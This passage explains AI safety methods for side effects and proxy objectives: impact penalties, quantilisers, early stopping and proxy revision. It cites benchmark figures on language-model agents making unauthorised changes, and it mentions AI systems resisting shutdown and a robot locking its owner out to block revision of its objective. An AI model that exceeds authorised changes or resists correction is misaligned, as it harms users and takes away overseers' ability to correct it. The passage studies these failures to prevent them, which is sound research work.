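A penalty that counts every physical detail equally is almost the same for a careful robot as for a clumsy one. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, warms the floor and moves dust about, whichever way it goes. Suppose a description of the room has a million details. Walking round the vase changes 900,000 of them and breaking it changes 900,010, so the deviations, as fractions of the total, are 0.90000 and 0.90001. If the detour reduces the robot's reward by 1 point, the penalty's weight must exceed 100,000 before the robot will take it. At that weight, the penalty for crossing the room by either route is more than 90,000 points, so for a reward of 50 the robot stays where it is.

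Overman and Bayati prove the general version for their penalty. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every action except the fallback has a positive penalty, then above some weight the agent takes the fallback action in every state. They use this as a safety guarantee because they assume the fallback does no harm. But if a penalty can't distinguish one action from another, the smallest weight that prevents the harm may also prevent every other action except the fallback.

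A coarser description avoids this, but the designer must choose what to include. If the description omits the vase's condition, breaking the vase incurs no penalty. If it includes a dial with 100 settings, relative reachability gives jamming the dial a deviation of 0.99, nearly twice that of breaking the vase. This difference comes from counting states, not from anyone's judgement that the dial matters more. If the designer had described the dial only as "high" or "low", the two deviations would have been equal.

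Turner replies that the designer doesn't have to know which states are valuable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's dissertation, reports that AUP produced cautious and effective behaviour even when the auxiliary rewards were random and so carried no information about the correct reward. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* argues that this happens because an agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the right one. For example, many goals become harder once the box is stuck in a corner.

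This improves on don't-disturb conditions because the designer has to supply a description in which a whole vase differs from a broken one, but doesn't have to say that whole vases are better. A random reward function still assigns numbers to the states in that description, so it can't protect a difference that the description leaves out. Inverse reward design has the same limit when the robot has no feature that responds to lava.

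These measures also protect only abilities, and people care about other things too. A car that races through a village at night wakes everyone up, but by morning it can reach all the states it could have reached anyway. Neither undiscounted relative reachability nor AUP penalises the noise unless it has a lasting effect on what the car can do. The abilities they measure are also the agent's own, so a robot that can buy an identical vase loses very little by breaking an heirloom.

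In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) extends the frame problem to values and argues that any fixed encoding of them will misfit situations that the system itself brings about. For example, a system might be trained to be transparent when this meant explaining its reasoning clearly. If it becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer, the old encoding can't distinguish clarity from accuracy. A penalty defined on a fixed description of states could go wrong in the same way. The argument is weaker against a description that people keep revising. Spizzirri replies that revision only makes the system pursue a changing target, but a designer may be satisfied with a system that follows the changes closely.

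In some settings, a designer can list everything that is allowed to change. SABENCH, the benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, lists the permitted changes for each of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counts any other change as damage. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, for example, cancelling the whole series counts as damage. Listing the permitted changes is shorter than listing everything in the office that the agent must leave alone, because each task needs only a few changes.

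Eleven language models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of their runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. Most of these cases came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two have the same subject. The benchmark counts any change as unauthorised until the agent has asked which one the user means. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

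Even here, the benchmark has to permit a few routine bookkeeping changes that the user never mentions. The approach works because the software records every change and allows only limited kinds of change. A robot in a kitchen changes far more things than anyone could authorise, so its designer would again have to decide which changes count.

### Weaker incentives

A designer can limit how hard the agent pursues the objective instead of adding a penalty. Holmström and Milgrom take this approach when they advise weaker rewards for measurable tasks, but in a simple case even a small reward can crowd out work that nobody measures.

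Suppose a teacher is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The school can measure the results of test preparation but not those of encouraging curiosity. With no bonus, the teacher has no reason to refuse the school's request to spend four hours on each. Even the smallest bonus for test scores makes an hour of test preparation worth more to the teacher than an hour of anything else, so the teacher spends all eight hours on it. If the value of the day is the hours spent on each multiplied together, it drops from 16 to 0.

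A teacher who got bored with test preparation would shift fewer hours to it, and a small bonus would then do less harm than a large one. Either way, the weaker incentive helps because the teacher is willing to do useful work without it. Weakening the incentive doesn't help when an optimiser is driven only by its objective. Multiplying −T by 0.01 leaves the ranking of trips unchanged, so a car that maximises it still drives at 180 km/h. The advice to weaken incentives is more relevant to a system that has already learned good habits, such as a language model that developers train to imitate people before they train it on rewards, because a weak reward changes those habits less than a strong one.

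### Sampling from the best of ordinary behaviour

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a more exact way to combine an objective with existing habits. Cross and colleagues describe it as selecting an action from the top fraction q of actions instead of the single best one, so it can be capable without necessarily over-optimising. The designer first chooses a base distribution, such as how ordinary drivers drive. The quantiliser ranks the possible actions by the objective, keeps the best ones until they make up a share q of the base distribution, and picks one of them at random, weighted by how common each is in that distribution. If the objective is a fast trip and q = 0.01, the car drives a trip picked at random from the fastest 1 per cent of ordinary drivers' trips.

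Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. If a is among the actions it keeps, Q(a) = p(a)/q, because rescaling a share q to a total of 1 divides every probability by q. If a is not among them, Q(a) = 0. An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability. In every case,

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

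Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof does not depend on what the cost measures, so the bound holds for injuries, noise, broken vases and anything else that nobody thought of. If ordinary drivers injure a passenger on one trip in 10,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so on at most one in 100. The worst case occurs if every injury happens on the fastest 1 per cent of trips, which is plausible.

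No other rule with the same guarantee can score higher on the objective. If a rule gave some action a probability above p(a)/q, a harm caused only by that action would break the bound. The quantiliser gives the best actions as much probability as this limit allows.

Quantilising also makes it less likely that a system lands on the narrow spike in Cross and colleagues' construction. If the base distribution lands on the spike one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 lands there at most one time in 10,000, whereas a maximiser always does. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to build systems that limit optimising power.

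The bound is weaker for long sequences of decisions. A car that quantilises ten successive choices with q = 0.5 can make a harmful sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilising whole trips limits the factor to 2, but the car then has to compare complete trips before it sets off. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe in the machine's actual situation. Habits that are safe for one human driver may not be safe when thousands of copies of the same system drive on the same road.

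A limit on harm doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Laidlaw and colleagues measure departure from ordinary behaviour with χ², which is 1/q − 1 for a quantiliser making a single choice. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and its scores are normally distributed. Choosing from the top half raises the proxy by about 0.80 standard deviations, and their bound then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.76, but under the bound the true reward could fall by up to 0.06. The true reward may well rise anyway, but a designer who wants to be sure of that from the correlation alone has to optimise very mildly.

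### Stopping early

If true utility tends to rise before it falls, the designer can also stop the optimiser partway. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski and colleagues derive a geometric rule for when to stop. They treat the proxy and true utility as two directions, and assume that the designer knows an upper limit on the angle between them. Any movement less than 90 degrees from the direction of true utility increases it. For example, if the two directions are at most 45 degrees apart, movement within 45 degrees of the proxy's direction can't reduce true utility, and the optimiser should stop when it has to turn further than that.

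In Neth's example, the proxy rewards only happiness, x, while true utility is x + y, where y is beauty, so their directions of increase are 45 degrees apart. Starting from (3, 3), the robot first uses spare resources to raise happiness, reaching (3.58, 3). To gain more happiness, it would then have to give up beauty, moving at 56 degrees to the proxy's direction, so it stops. True utility is then 6.58, and carrying on would have reduced it to 4.25. Had the world started at (1, 4), the robot would have traded beauty for happiness until both were about 3.32, the best possible outcome.

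The rule doesn't require measuring true utility, but it does require a limit on the angle. A designer who has forgotten a quantity is likely to set that limit too low. If true utility is x + 5y, for example, the angle is nearly 79 degrees. A designer who assumed a limit of 45 degrees would let the robot starting at (1, 4) keep trading away beauty long after this had become harmful.

Neth discusses a less formal version that he calls chill optimisation. People let the system run, stop it when they notice things getting worse, and try to write a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. He considers it plausible for public policy, although a government may have legal or institutional reasons to continue a policy. But the harm may appear only after a delay, and true utility may fall from the first step, so even stopping promptly doesn't guarantee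 an improvement on the starting state. An AI system may also resist being switched off, though Neth thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than writing an optimal proxy for every situation.

### Holding the rest fixed and revising the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* offers two remedies for the losses that its theorems predict. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any unnamed attribute. The designer then gives the robot a proxy objective, which is true utility as a function of the named attributes, with the others fixed at their present values. Because the unnamed attributes never change, the proxy equals true utility in every state the robot can reach.

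In the post-ranking example, suppose the service starts with revenue A and engagement B at 2 and with diversity C and well-being D at 6. With C and D held at 6, the service can still raise A and B to 3.74, which increases true utility from 16 to 19.5. Unrestricted optimisation of the same proxy would lower true utility to 14.1. But if C and D start at 6.78, the service is already using all its resources and can't raise any quantity without reducing another. The restriction then blocks exchanges that would increase true utility as well as those that would lower it.

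The paper concedes that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and points to impact penalties as a first attempt. Neth objects that people often leave attributes out because they can't measure them, and that it may be impossible to hold an attribute constant if nobody can measure it.

The second remedy is to let a person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because a robot that may destroy a huge amount of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one can do so before the first revision. The only safe policy is then to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, one that reduces unnamed attributes only as much as its gains in the named ones require. If the person names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility per unit of resources, then raising the proxy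 also raises true utility as long as the robot stays close to the starting state. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for the person to revise the proxy before it moves too far from that state.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. The service that starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6.78 needs two rounds:

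| | A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| After naming A and C | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6.78 | 18.8 |
| After naming B and D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each objective in this process names at most two of the four attributes, but the person choosing the objectives has to know how sensitive all four are at every round. Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute as well as true utility, and that someone who could do so would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on the compactness condition that he criticises. He still accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent the harm.

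Revising a robot's objective also requires the robot to allow it, which the household robot did not do when it locked its owner out. A proxy that covers only two attributes gives a robot no reason to allow revision.
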